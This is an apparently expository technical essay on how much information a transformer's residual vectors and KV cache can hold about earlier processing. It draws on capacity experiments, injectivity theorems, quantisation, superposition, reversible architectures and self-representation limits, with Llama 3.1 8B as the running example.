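An accuracy of 99% can hide serious errors. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, repeated the 1,568-token experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and got 99.96% of tokens right under teacher forcing. When the model had to continue from its own output, accuracy fell to an average of 40% and varied enormously between texts. In a related set of runs, the errors were almost always at the first or second token. After such an error, the model continues a different text, and the rest of the stored information is useless.

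Tarasov and colleagues added one token at a time and stopped when the optimiser could no longer find a vector that reproduced the whole text perfectly. On Llama 3.1 8B, this gave an average of 1,438 tokens and 4,391 bits. Requiring perfect reproduction lowers the measured capacity by only about a tenth, to 6.7% of the nominal capacity.

Tarasov and colleagues recovered most of that loss by changing how they searched for the vector. They wrote it as Wz + b, where z has only 256 numbers, and trained the matrix W and the vectors z and b together for each text. This form can still produce any vector, since b can take any value, but it changes the path of the optimisation. The average rose to 4,814 bits. The same change, with 32 numbers in z, raised the figure for Gemma 3 4B from 783 bits to 2,141. The ordinary search had missed much better vectors, so these measurements are lower limits on what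 an input vector can store.

However, they are unlikely to approach 65,536 bits, because many different vectors reproduce the same text. Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search from different random starting points and found that two vectors for the same text were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Such duplicates use up capacity. If 2^60,000 vectors reproduced each text, only 5,536 bits would remain to tell texts apart. The method also doesn't save disk space, because the vector takes up more room than the text stored as plain characters.

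### Vectors that the model writes itself

In all these experiments, an optimiser outside the model wrote the vector, with access to the target text and thousands of attempts, whereas a model in ordinary use has to write its residual vectors in a single pass. The results don't show that the model's layers could pack 4,866 bits into one vector, and training doesn't directly reward doing so.

Measuring at the input also favours a high result, because all 32 layers of Llama can work together to decode the vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut pretrained models down to their first few layers, repaired them with brief training and repeated the measurement. The more layers they kept, the more a vector could store. A vector halfway through the model has fewer layers left to decode it, so its usable capacity is probably smaller.

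Storing a text this way also disrupts the model. With the trained vector in front of the input, models did somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions and failed almost completely on tasks where they had to generate an answer, even though the original text was still in the context. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model towards one output without giving it information it can use flexibly.

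*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the entropy of vectors that a model produced itself. It runs 262,144 sentences through Llama 3.2 1B and estimates the entropy at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. At each layer, the estimate rises with the length of the preceding text and then levels off. Deeper layers level off later and at a higher value. The paper interprets this as a fixed bandwidth for each layer, with any excess information lost or distorted.

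This bears more directly on self-representation than a vector optimised from outside does, but it can't replace the capacity measurements. A sample of 262,144 vectors can directly demonstrate at most 18 bits of entropy, since 2^18 = 262,144. Any higher estimate depends on assumptions about how the vectors would vary in a larger sample. The estimate could also level off while details of the earlier text survive in differences between vectors that are too small for it to detect.

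### Why unique hidden states do not break the limit

The injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues seems to contradict the break-even length. Under the theorem, any two different prompts will, with probability one, produce different vectors at the last position. If this held exactly for a running model, that one vector alone would identify a context of 131,072 tokens, and with it the full state.

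The theorem requires random initial weights, training by gradient descent, a finite vocabulary and a finite maximum input length. Every component of the network must also be real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly near any point. Common smooth activation functions such as GELU meet this condition.

"With probability one" refers to the random choice of initial weights. Some weights cause collisions. For example, if two tokens have the same embedding, the model cannot distinguish two prompts that differ only in which of those tokens they use. But a random draw produces exactly equal embeddings with probability zero.

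Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the same either-or argument to the last position at each layer.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-position vectors. They set the threshold for a collision at a distance of 0.000001 and found none in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.129 apart halfway through. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each and compared the resulting vectors. In Gemma 3 1B, they found no collisions among 343 billion pairs.

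These searches can't test the theorem near the break-even length. If the vectors took M equally likely values, 5 billion random pairs would contain about 5 billion / M collisions. Finding none suggests M is at least a few billion, or about 32 bits. The distances between the vectors suggest the true figure is higher, but no feasible sample could distinguish a capacity of 10,000 bits from one of 60,000.

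The theorem and the pigeonhole limit are compatible because the theorem treats activations as real numbers, with infinitely many digits. A single such number can identify a text of any length. For example, one could write each token's vocabulary index as six digits and join them after the decimal point, so that tokens 4,917, 88 and 120,003 become 0.004917000088120003. The 16-bit format that Llama uses would keep only two or three significant digits of this number, too few even for the first token.

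A vector of 4,096 such numbers can take far more values, but still only finitely many. At full context, each value would have to represent about 2^2,160,000 texts on average. The conclusion of Nikolaou and colleagues that last-position vectors preserve the full input therefore cannot hold for every long context in a real model. Their theorem excludes quantisation, and ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is a kind of quantisation.

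Collisions are certain to exist beyond 3,860 tokens, but quite possibly none will ever occur in use. Even 2^100 contexts, far more than models will ever process, would fill only a tiny fraction of the 2^65,536 possible values.

### How many bits per number matter

The nominal capacity assumes that all 16 bits of each number can help tell contexts apart. Von Strauss tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen models by rounding their activations more coarsely. The sampled prompts still produced no collisions at 8 bits per number and only a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

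Those collisions occurred because some prompts produced vectors so close together that rounding made them equal. The vectors had enough room, since with a width of 4,096, even 4 bits per number give a nominal capacity of 16,384 bits, far more than any sample of prompts requires. Von Strauss also found that when the context is longer, the hardest pairs to separate lie closer together relative to the number of tokens in which they differ. Usable precision may therefore run out sooner for long texts, which need the most bits.

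Coarser rounding than this can leave predictions nearly as good. The 3-bit compression experiments of Tomar and colleagues barely changed perplexity. But perplexity is a poor test of whether a vector identifies its context, because a model can still predict the next word accurately after losing the exact wording of a distant paragraph.

Most studies of quantisation concern weights, and their figures don't transfer directly to activations. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences and measured how much they stored. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised storage only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. According to the paper, developers can also reduce language models to fewer than 2 bits per weight and keep much of their usefulness. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they rounded the weights of Llama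 3.1 8B to 4 bits. Rounding the weights does not force the activations onto an equally coarse grid, so this result is not evidence that 4-bit activations would be enough.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the break-even length falls in proportion to the precision. The table below uses 3.05 bits per token, the figure that Tarasov and colleagues' results imply for likely text. Its last row divides the measured capacity by the same figure.

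| Bits per number | Bits in one vector | Any possible text | Likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 3,860 tokens | 21,500 tokens |
| 8 | 32,768 | 1,930 tokens | 10,700 tokens |
| 4 | 16,384 | 970 tokens | 5,400 tokens |
| 1.19 (measured) | 4,866 | 290 tokens | 1,600 tokens |

Only the 16-bit row is a proven limit for the model as people usually run it. The measured row shows what one kind of search has achieved.

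### Why a count of directions is not a count of bits

Estimates of how many concepts a residual vector can represent are much larger. Many researchers think that language models represent each concept, or feature, as a direction in the residual stream. A space of d dimensions has only d exactly perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Representing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

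Guha estimates how many such directions different models have room for. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. Guha first computes the overlap between all pairs of token embeddings and takes the mean plus two standard deviations as the overlap, ε, that the model tolerates. For Llama 3.1 8B this is 0.055. Guha then arranges up to 32,000 vectors by optimisation, so that their largest overlap is as small as possible, and fits a formula to the results:

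k ≤ d · exp(d · ε² / C), with C ≈ 1.293

A version with four fitted constants gives k = 6.37 million directions for Llama 3.1 8B.

This figure is very uncertain. The simpler formula gives about 69 million with the same inputs. The estimate also ranges from 1.8 million for Qwen 3 235B to 133 million for Mistral 7B, though the models have the same width, because ε is squared inside an exponential. Guha warns that the absolute values are unreliable, and that using embeddings to estimate the tolerance for features is a hypothesis.

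The formula also concerns the largest overlap between any two directions, while some pairs of embeddings exceed the tolerance. For random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the mean overlap plus two standard deviations is about 0.031 whether there are a thousand directions or a trillion, so this measure alone doesn't limit their number. The figure of 6.37 million isn't a true maximum either, because Kerdock sets, a construction from coding theory, give 8.4 million directions in 4,096 dimensions with no overlap above 1/64, or about 0.016.

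Researchers also disagree about how much optimisation helps. The forum post *How much superposition is there?* argues that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are already so close to perpendicular that optimising them can't meaningfully improve on this. Guha's fitted formulas imply a largest overlap of about 0.088 for 32,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 0.025 for optimised ones. Whether that improvement is meaningful depends on how many features the model uses at once.

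Even an exact count of directions gives only the number of different features a vector could represent, not how many it can represent together, so it isn't a capacity in bits. Singling out one of 6.37 million directions takes log₂(6.37 million), or about 22.6 bits. Recording independently whether each of those features is present would take 6.37 million bits, which the pigeonhole principle rules out because it is 97 times the vector's nominal capacity.

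The number of features present at once matters because their overlaps add up. Suppose that no two directions overlap by more than 0.055 and that nine features are present, each with strength 1. A reader can test for a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction. The result is at least 1 − 8 × 0.055 = 0.56 if the feature is present and at most 9 × 0.055 = 0.50 if it is absent, so the test is always correct. With ten features the ranges overlap, and errors become possible. A choice of nine features out of 6.37 million carries about 185 bits. In practice many overlaps cancel, so a vector can represent more features if occasional errors are acceptable. A choice of a hundred features would carry about 1,740 bits.

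*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) derives how the required width grows with m, the number of possible features, and k, the number present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If each feature has to be readable with a dot product, a width proportional to k² log m is enough, and a much smaller width is not. The k² comes from interference between features. At width d, random directions overlap by roughly √(log m / d), and this has to stay below about 1/k so that k overlaps don't outweigh the feature being read. Doubling the number of features present at once therefore takes about four times the width with dot products, but only about twice the width with unrestricted decoding.

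## What a vector determines and what the network can read from it

A model's representation of itself depends on the decoder, as do the features that Garg and colleagues studied. Below the break-even length, a residual vector could determine the full state, but the model can use that information only if later parts of the network can decode it.

### Information relative to a decoder

Shannon's measure of information doesn't depend on how hard a message is to decode. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone else.

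Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a chosen set of decoders, V. Each decoder f receives a vector X and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y, the thing it has to predict. If the true value had probability p, the decoder pays −log₂ p bits. V-information is the reduction in the average cost that X makes possible:

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any f in V can reach
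I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

V must also let a decoder ignore X, so that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, V-information reduces to the variance that a linear regression explains.

On the rewired lamp panel, the two measures can differ by one bit. Lamp C lights exactly when A and B differ, and all four states of A and B are equally likely. A and B determine C, so they carry one bit of Shannon information about it. But if the decoder can only take a weighted sum of A and B (1 for on, 0 for off) and convert it into a probability, no weights do better than always answering 50%, so the V-information is zero. If the decoder can also read a neuron that outputs 1 when A and B are both on and 0 otherwise, the V-information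 rises to one bit, because A + B − 2 × (the neuron's output) equals C in all four states.

The neuron made the answer readable without adding anything that A and B did not already determine. Computation can create V-information in this way, but not Shannon information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap, in which a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information but a given decoder can use very little of it.

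Kuratov and colleagues use a measure of this kind, information gain, in their capacity experiments. The decoder is all the layers of one frozen model.

For self-representation, the decoder is the part of the network after the vector. A vector at layer ℓ has L − ℓ layers left, so at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B it has eight. One could take V to be every function that eight layers of this size could compute with some choice of weights. Nine layers could always do at least as well with the same vector, because the ninth layer's weights could be chosen so that it adds nothing to the stream.

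This gives an upper limit on what training could make readable. The trained model has one set of weights and may ignore much of what other weights could extract. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a vector. If the probe succeeds, the property can be read from the vector. To find out whether the model reads it, they have to change that property in the vector and see whether the model's later computation changes.

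### Recovering a text by gradient search

A decoder outside the model can use much more computation than the model's remaining layers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* measures this for GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. Its decoder searches for the tokens of a ten-token prompt from left to right, using the model's weights and the last-layer vectors at all positions. At each position, it starts with an arbitrary embedding and adjusts it by gradient steps until the model, given the tokens already recovered, produces nearly the right vector. It then tries the real tokens closest to that embedding and keeps the first one that reproduces the vector.

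With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the search recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5% of 200 prompts. The paper attributes the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with 2,000 candidates recovered about 84%. Most errors were on very common words such as "the" and "and", whose embeddings lie close to many others. One wrong token then spoiled the recovery of every later token.

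The more accurate setting took 27.5 seconds per token on a GPU. On 100 prompts that both methods attempted, the published code for SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, recovered every prompt at 0.65 seconds per token. The vectors contained the same information in both cases, so only the decoding differed.

GPT-2 could not run either search on its own last-layer vectors. Each gradient step runs the whole network forwards and then backwards, and a search can take up to 2,000 steps for one token. After the last layer, the only operation left is the unembedding, which converts the vector into scores for the next token.

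The task would also be much harder with a single vector. Both methods have a vector for every position, so they can check each token in turn. With only the final vector, a search can't confirm the first token until it has guessed the rest. An exhaustive search would therefore have to try whole texts, about 10⁵¹ of them for ten tokens of Llama's vocabulary. A better search might need far fewer, and other researchers have trained separate models to reconstruct text from a single sentence embedding. But the injectivity theorem concerns what the vector determines, so it gives no reason to expect that a few remaining layers could decode the text.

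### Running the layers backwards

Some networks make decoding much easier, because their design allows a program to recompute each layer's input exactly from its output. Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*, introduced one such design for image classification. They split the activations into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and each block updates one half at a time:

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)
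y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

To go backwards, a program subtracts the same terms in the opposite order:

x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)
x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂)

For example, let F(u) = u² and G(u) = 3u, and start with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Then y₁ = 1 + 4 = 5 and y₂ = 2 + 15 = 17. Going backwards, x₂ = 17 − 15 = 2 and x₁ = 5 − 4 = 1. To recover x₁, the program computes F again and subtracts the result, so F does not have to be invertible (squaring loses the sign).

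Gomez and colleagues designed their reversible network to save memory during training, which is also the purpose of the recomputation that Korthikanti and colleagues describe. They put the extra computation at 33% in theory and closer to 50% in practice. The network had an error rate of 23.10% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, compared with 23.01% for an ordinary network of similar size.

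*Reformer* (Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya, 2020) applied the design to transformers, with attention as F and the MLP as G. Each half has the full width of the model, so every position has two residual vectors. This version performed as well as an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters.

Recent designs also need two vectors per position. Gal, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning*, compute each layer's result from the two before it:

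p(ℓ+1) = p(ℓ−1) + 2h · f(p(ℓ))

Here f is a complete transformer layer and h is a fixed step size. Given two successive results, a program can recover the one before them by subtraction, and repeat this back to the embeddings. Gal and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models of this type, with up to about 770 million parameters, and reached losses close to or slightly lower than those of ordinary models.

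*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) reports using Gal and colleagues' approach in a model with about 119 billion parameters, trained on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The model uses a recurrent design in place of full attention. The paper gives no benchmark scores and no comparison with a non-reversible version, so it is evidence that such training is feasible at this size, but it doesn't show whether reversibility reduces quality.

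A Llama layer, which does not have this design, computes x′ = x + f(x). Recovering x from x′ therefore means solving x = x′ − f(x), which has x on both sides. Gal and colleagues describe a method that starts with x′ as a guess for x and repeatedly inserts the latest guess on the right. If f(x) = 0.2x and x′ = 12, the guesses are 12, 9.6, 10.08 and 9.984, which approach the correct value of 10. If f(x) = 2x and x′ = 30, the guesses are 30, −30 and 90, which move further from the correct value of 10, even though x′ still determines x (x = x′/3). The method works when a layer changes the stream only slightly, as many trained layers do.

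Rounding also limits exact recovery. Because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 in Llama's 16-bit format, subtracting the 1 gives 255. *On Exact Bit-level Reversible Transformers Without Changing Architectures* (2024) finds that such errors grow substantially from the top layer to the bottom. Its solution is to round the activations to a fixed grid and store a small amount of extra information during the forward pass. Gomez and colleagues suggest fixed-point numbers, which a program can add and subtract without rounding.

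The limit for a single vector still applies to all of these designs. If Llama 3.1 8B had a reversible design, a program could store two vectors at each position instead of 33 residual vectors, and storage would not grow with depth. The program would still need both vectors at every position, because F includes attention and takes the whole context as input, so storage would still grow with context length.

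### What the remaining layers could undo

Even in a perfectly reversible model, the remaining layers would not automatically recover the earlier states. Going backwards from layer ℓ requires recomputing the functions of layers ℓ, ℓ − 1 and so on with their original weights. But the forward pass continues to layer ℓ + 1, which has its own weights and cannot load another layer's. A training program can run the layers backwards only because it stores all the weights as data and can apply any layer at any time.

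Training could in principle give the later layers copies of the earlier functions. Undoing ℓ layers would then take about ℓ more layers, unless there were a shortcut, and only L − ℓ remain. At layer 16 of a 32-layer model, the remaining 16 layers would be just enough to recover the embeddings, leaving none to predict the next token. At layer 24, the model could undo only eight of the 24 layers.

Undoing a layer also removes its result from the stream. If layer 17 subtracts exactly what layer 16 added, the stream returns to its value after layer 15, and the model can no longer read the output of layer 16 from it. To compare that output with the earlier value, the model would have to keep a copy of one of them, which would take up width. A model could have room for copies of a few important results, but not all.

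These limits apply to recovering the whole state. To use a particular intermediate result, later layers only need earlier ones to leave it in a form they can read. Training favours this for results that improve predictions, but puts no comparable pressure on the network to make the rest of the state readable.

### Simulating one transformer inside another

A model might compute its own processing a second time instead of running its layers backwards. Research on transformers that simulate other transformers gives some idea of what this would require. *Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) describes the most detailed construction, a transformer with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In one forward pass, it can run a 125-million-parameter transformer, train the smaller model briefly on part of the input and then run the updated version.

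The outer model receives the inner model's weights as activations, in extra vectors placed before the text. The inner model's weights have to change while the outer model processes the text, so they can't be stored in the outer model's own weights, which stay fixed. An attention head computes the dot product of each row of weights with the inner model's activations, just as it normally compares keys with a query. Panigrahi and colleagues pack four rows into each extra vector, which makes the outer model four times as wide as the inner one. For an inner width of 768, the outer width is 3,072, and one 768 × 768 matrix takes up 192 extra vectors.

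They kept the outer model small by approximating the training step. The simulated training ignores how changes in attention weights would affect the result, and it updates only the value matrices inside each attention block. They write that an exact version is possible but would be orders of magnitude larger. The approximation still works fairly well. Across seven text-classification tasks with no examples in the prompt, the inner model, OPT-125M, averaged 68.6% on its own, 72.0% with simulated training and 73.2% with ordinary training.

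The outer model has up to 16 times as many parameters as the inner one, but it uses many of them to compute gradients and apply updates, so simulation alone would need fewer. A large model that only had to run a smaller one unchanged could include the smaller model's weights among its own and run it in part of its width, with little more computation than the smaller model normally needs.

Neither arrangement lets a model simulate all of itself. Panigrahi and colleagues' outer model is larger than the inner model it simulates, and a model that runs a copy in part of its width has only that part for the copy. Panigrahi and colleagues also built their construction by hand. It shows that a transformer's weights can implement such a simulation, but they acknowledge that it offers limited insight into what existing trained models do.

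Other constructions are designed to be general. *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention* (2025) proves that one transformer can simulate any single-layer transformer encoder of a given size. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (2026) covers deeper models, using a transformer whose weights stay fixed and whose input embedding specifies which model to simulate. With two or more heads, any such construction that reproduces the simulated model's attention patterns needs resources that grow exponentially with depth. This is not a lower bound for self-simulation, because a model simulating itself doesn't need to handle every other transformer of the same size.

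A model also has less need to simulate itself than to simulate something else, because it has already computed its own activations. Recomputing them would help only to recover results that later layers can no longer read.

### When the vector is part of the state

Another argument against complete self-representation applies regardless of computing power. The vector is part of the state it represents, so it must also represent itself, and this regress rules out a literal copy of the state.

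An identifying code does not face the same problem. Take the rewired panel, with lamp C lighting when A and B differ, and add two more lamps as a register. Lamp D always matches A, and lamp E always matches C. The enlarged panel still has only four possible states:

| A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off | off |
| off | on | on | off | on |
| on | off | on | on | on |
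| on | on | off | on | off |

D and E have a different combination of settings in each row, so anyone who knows the wiring can work out the settings of all five lamps from these two. The register doesn't need a second, smaller register inside it, because it already shows its own settings.

The same register fails in the original panel, where A, B and C are independent, because D and E do not determine B. Moving the register outside the panel would not help, because the failure comes from the amount of information in A, B and C.

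In any deterministic system, a code computed from the rest of the state adds no entropy, just as later layers add none. The code therefore needs enough room for the information in the rest of the state, but no extra room for itself. In Llama 3.1 8B, the break-even length is the same whether or not the full state includes the vector.

A real contradiction can arise when a prediction affects the thing it predicts. Suppose a sixth lamp, F, has a circuit that reads D and E, predicts whether F will light and then makes F do the opposite, so its prediction is always wrong. D and E still determine F, and an observer who knows about the reversal can always predict F correctly. A model with such a circuit could carry complete information about its own output but be unable to predict that output with the circuit.

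### A theorem about self-representation in physical systems

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue for a much broader limit in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*. They conclude that no system can represent itself completely by adding a meta-level component, one that observes, represents or controls the rest.

Fields and colleagues consider a finite physical system that interacts with its environment through a boundary. They assume that the two are separable, so that each has its own state, and that only a limited number of bits can cross the boundary. The system can obtain information only by measuring bits on the boundary. To interpret a measurement, it needs a physical standard of comparison, just as measuring length requires something like a metre stick. They call this standard a quantum reference frame. It is in effect a computation that the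 system performs on some of the boundary bits.

If a reference frame reads m bits, building it takes more than m binary components. For a simple decision tree, the number grows as m² log₂ m, which is 192 for m = 8, up to a constant factor. Fields and colleagues argue that the frame therefore has access to too few bits to count its own components, and that it also can't determine what output it would give for every possible input. Their theorem extends these limits to other reference frames in the same system and to one component observing another. A corollary is that any model a system has, however many meta-level layers it contains, will be incomplete because it will fail to predict some inputs.

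For non-quantum systems, the paper connects the theorem to two older results. Moore's theorem shows that no finite series of input-output measurements can determine what a black box computes. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program computes, even given its code.

Fields and colleagues apply the theorem to neural networks. Each unit's activation is available only to units downstream of it, and no component has access to the whole architecture or to the function the network computes. A network that explains its own behaviour therefore can't have full access to the computation it is explaining.

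They add that the theorem allows a system to have a model of itself, but prevents it from building that model out of its own observations or testing the model against them.

### Whether the theorem applies to a program with known weights

A language model on a digital computer satisfies some of these assumptions. It is finite, and its layers have clear boundaries because each receives only the residual stream. The assumption that all information comes from measurement fits less well. Training can build information about a model into its weights, and a program can contain its own source code without having examined itself. Fields and colleagues allow for this when they write that a system can learn self-models under supervision from its environment.

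The counting step in the proof depends on the same assumption. A reference frame with access to m bits can't inspect more than m components at once, but writing down the number of components takes far fewer bits. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 128 billion bits, a number that can be written in 37 bits. A model could store this number if training supplied it, but could not obtain it by inspecting each bit.

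The theorem also concerns something different from an identifying code. It limits what a system can find out about its architecture and its behaviour on all possible inputs. An identifying code has to single out the activations that occurred on one input, and whoever decodes it already has the weights. The five-lamp panel has such a code, even though its register does not determine the wiring. The corollary about unpredictable inputs is true of language models, which can't predict with certainty what a user will type, but it doesn't limit how completely a vector can represent text the model has already received.

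The two older theorems apply even less directly. Moore's theorem is about an observer who sees only a machine's inputs and outputs, whereas we can read a transformer's weights, which specify exactly what it computes. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, including ones that may run forever. A transformer's forward pass always finishes, so we can find its output for any given text by running it. With a fixed context length, there are also only finitely many texts, so we could in principle test them all, although |V|¹³¹⁰⁷² is far too many in practice.

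There is still a limit on how a model could check its beliefs about its own weights. Suppose an engineer changes the row of Llama's embedding table for a token that does not occur in the current text. The model's behaviour on other texts changes, but every activation in its full state for this text stays the same. Nothing the model computes while processing this text could reveal the change, even if one of its vectors identified that state completely.

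## What later positions can reach through attention

Attention lets each position look up results that the model stored at every earlier position, so a transformer never has to fit its earlier processing into one vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, each token adds 128 KB of keys and values to the KV cache, or about 1.05 million bits, while the token itself contains at most 17 bits. The cache therefore has room to identify the full state at any context length, and the break-even length of 3,860 tokens doesn't apply to it.

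This is a serious objection to comparing the full state with a single vector. A historian can answer questions about an archive without memorising it, as long as the archive contains the right document and the historian can find it. Under the lookup standard, a model also needs only access to the relevant information. Whether it has access depends on which parts of the state it stores, which layers can read them and how much information one lookup can return.

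### Two information highways

In *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, Sotala credits the pseudonymous researcher janus with explaining how a model could draw on its earlier internal states when asked about them. Janus and Antra Tessera founded Anima Labs, an institute that studies language models, in 2025. *A Conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), an account of a November 2025 meeting, describes the explanation as a Twitter post with a diagram of information flow.

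According to this argument, a transformer has two information highways. The residual stream carries information up through the layers at one position, while keys and values carry it across to later positions. The values are large enough to pass on nearly everything in the residual vector, and information can travel between two distant points by an astronomical number of routes. On this argument, it is therefore wrong to say that transformers cannot in principle introspect on what they did at earlier tokens. This doesn't imply that they keep a complete record, and the width of the stream limits both highways.

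The claim about values is accurate for models whose heads don't share keys and values. In those models, the value vectors of one layer contain d numbers in total, as many as the residual vector. They can preserve everything in that vector except its overall scale, which the normalisation step removes.

In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the value matrices reduce the stream's 4,096 numbers to only 1,024, in 8 sets of 128. At least 3,072 independent directions in the stream therefore have no effect on that layer's values. Other layers can read other directions, and the stream changes slowly enough that several successive layers might together pass on most of a vector. A later position would then receive the vector in pieces, at different layers, and would need room for all of them in its own stream.

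A head also outputs a weighted average of the values at different positions. If it puts equal weight on two positions with values 3 and 5, it outputs 4, the same as it would for 2 and 6. To copy from one position, it has to put nearly all its weight there. In a full context of 131,072 tokens, a weight of 99% requires that position's score to exceed the others by about 16.4, assuming the others are all equal. A large enough difference makes the copy as accurate as the number format allows.

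### Many routes into one vector

Suppose information has to move r positions to the right and u layers up. It passes through u + 1 attention blocks, and each one can move it any number of positions, including none. The number of ways to divide r positions among u + 1 blocks is

C(r + u, u) = (r + u)! / (r! · u!)

For two positions and one layer, this gives three routes, because a route can cover both positions in the lower block, both in the upper block, or one in each. Between the first and last attention blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, u is 31. Two tokens 1,000 positions apart then have about 2 × 10⁵⁹ routes between them, and the two ends of a full context have about 5 × 10¹²⁴.

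However, every route out of an earlier position begins with the keys and values stored there, and every route into a later vector ends in the same 4,096 numbers. The routes are therefore not separate channels, and the later vector can take at most 2^65,536 values no matter how many routes lead to it.

Suppose the residual stream is one number wide and an earlier position holds the number x. Three routes multiply x by 2, 3 and −1 and add the results to the stream at a later position. The later position receives 2x + 3x − x = 4x, which contains no more information than x. If the earlier position holds two numbers, x and y, the routes can deliver a combination such as 4x + y, but one number of the same precision can't preserve both.

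Extra routes can still be useful. If each one adds its own small rounding error, averaging several copies of the same number can give a more accurate one. Different routes also pass through different layers, so one may deliver a result in a form that the later position can read while another does not. However, Lee and Clark (2026) argue in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* that redundancy arises when direct attention between two tokens is mismatched with the indirect paths through the tokens in between.

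Information also moves only upwards through the layers. Information that reaches a new position in layer 10 enters the stream after that layer has computed its keys and values, so it can't move to another position before layer 11. A chain of computation through keys and values alone therefore ends after 32 layers, however many positions it crosses. Janus's description of transformers as recurrent is correct only if it includes the generated tokens, which are the only path from the last layer back to the first.

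### Reading at the same layer

A post by nostalgebraist, *information flow in transformers*, explains this restriction by comparing the model to a computer program that runs once for each position. The program has one block of memory per layer. When it reaches a block, it writes its own entry and immediately reads the entries that earlier runs left there. It must use every block exactly once, in order.

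The more processing an entry has had, the fewer layers remain in which later positions can use it. In Llama 3.1 8B, later positions can first read what layer 20 adds to the stream when they reach layer 21, which leaves 12 layers to work with it. They can read a result from layer 31 only in layer 32, after which just one MLP remains. Results from early layers stay readable for longer, provided nothing overwrites them in the stream.

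This restriction exists because of how transformers are trained, as nostalgebraist explains. During training the whole text is available in advance, so the hardware can compute layer 1 at all positions at once, then layer 2, and so on. If layer 1 at each position needed a result from layer 32 at the previous one, the positions would have to run one after another, and transformers would lose most of their speed advantage over older recurrent networks. When a model generates text, the restriction looks unnecessary, because the keys and values of all 32 layers already exist for every earlier position and the software could let layer 1 read them.

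### What later positions can't read

Llama 3.1 8B computes 790,528 numbers for each position, not counting its attention weights. Later positions can directly use only the keys and values, which make up 8.3% of those numbers.

| Part of the state at position i | Numbers | How later positions can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 32,768 | In weighted averages, at the same layer |
| Keys | 32,768 | Through the weights they receive, at the same layer |
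| Residual vectors entering the 32 layers | 131,072 | Through the keys and values computed from them |
| MLP activations, layers 1–31 | 444,416 | After projection to 4,096 numbers per layer |
| Queries and attention weights, layers 1–31 | 126,976 + 992 × i | Through what the heads add to the stream |
| Queries and attention weights, layer 32 | 4,096 + 32 × i | Through the chosen token |
| MLP activations, layer 32 | 14,336 | Through the chosen token |
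| Residual vector after layer 32 | 4,096 | Through the chosen token |

The MLP activations are the largest group in the table for short texts. If two neurons have the same output vector, the stream receives only their sum, so activations of 3 and 1 have the same effect as 2 and 2. With 14,336 neurons and 4,096 outputs, each MLP's activations can change in at least 10,240 independent directions without changing what it writes. The stream as a whole may still determine the activations, since they are a function of the MLP's input vector, but recovering them would require solving for that vector and running the same MLP again.

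Attention patterns disappear in a similar way. A head at position 131,072 computes 131,072 weights but outputs only 128 numbers. If three earlier positions have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), a head outputs (½, ½) whether it splits its weight evenly between the first two or puts it all on the third. A later position can't recover from this output which positions the head attended to, unless the values themselves encode where they came from.

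The keys are still in the cache, but to reproduce the earlier attention pattern, the later position would also need the original query, which the model discarded. The vector that produced a query in layer 12 first becomes readable in layer 12, after the later position has computed its own query for that layer. The later position could build an approximate query from a similar vector from layer 11, but the model would have to learn to do this in training and also correct for the rotation that encodes position.

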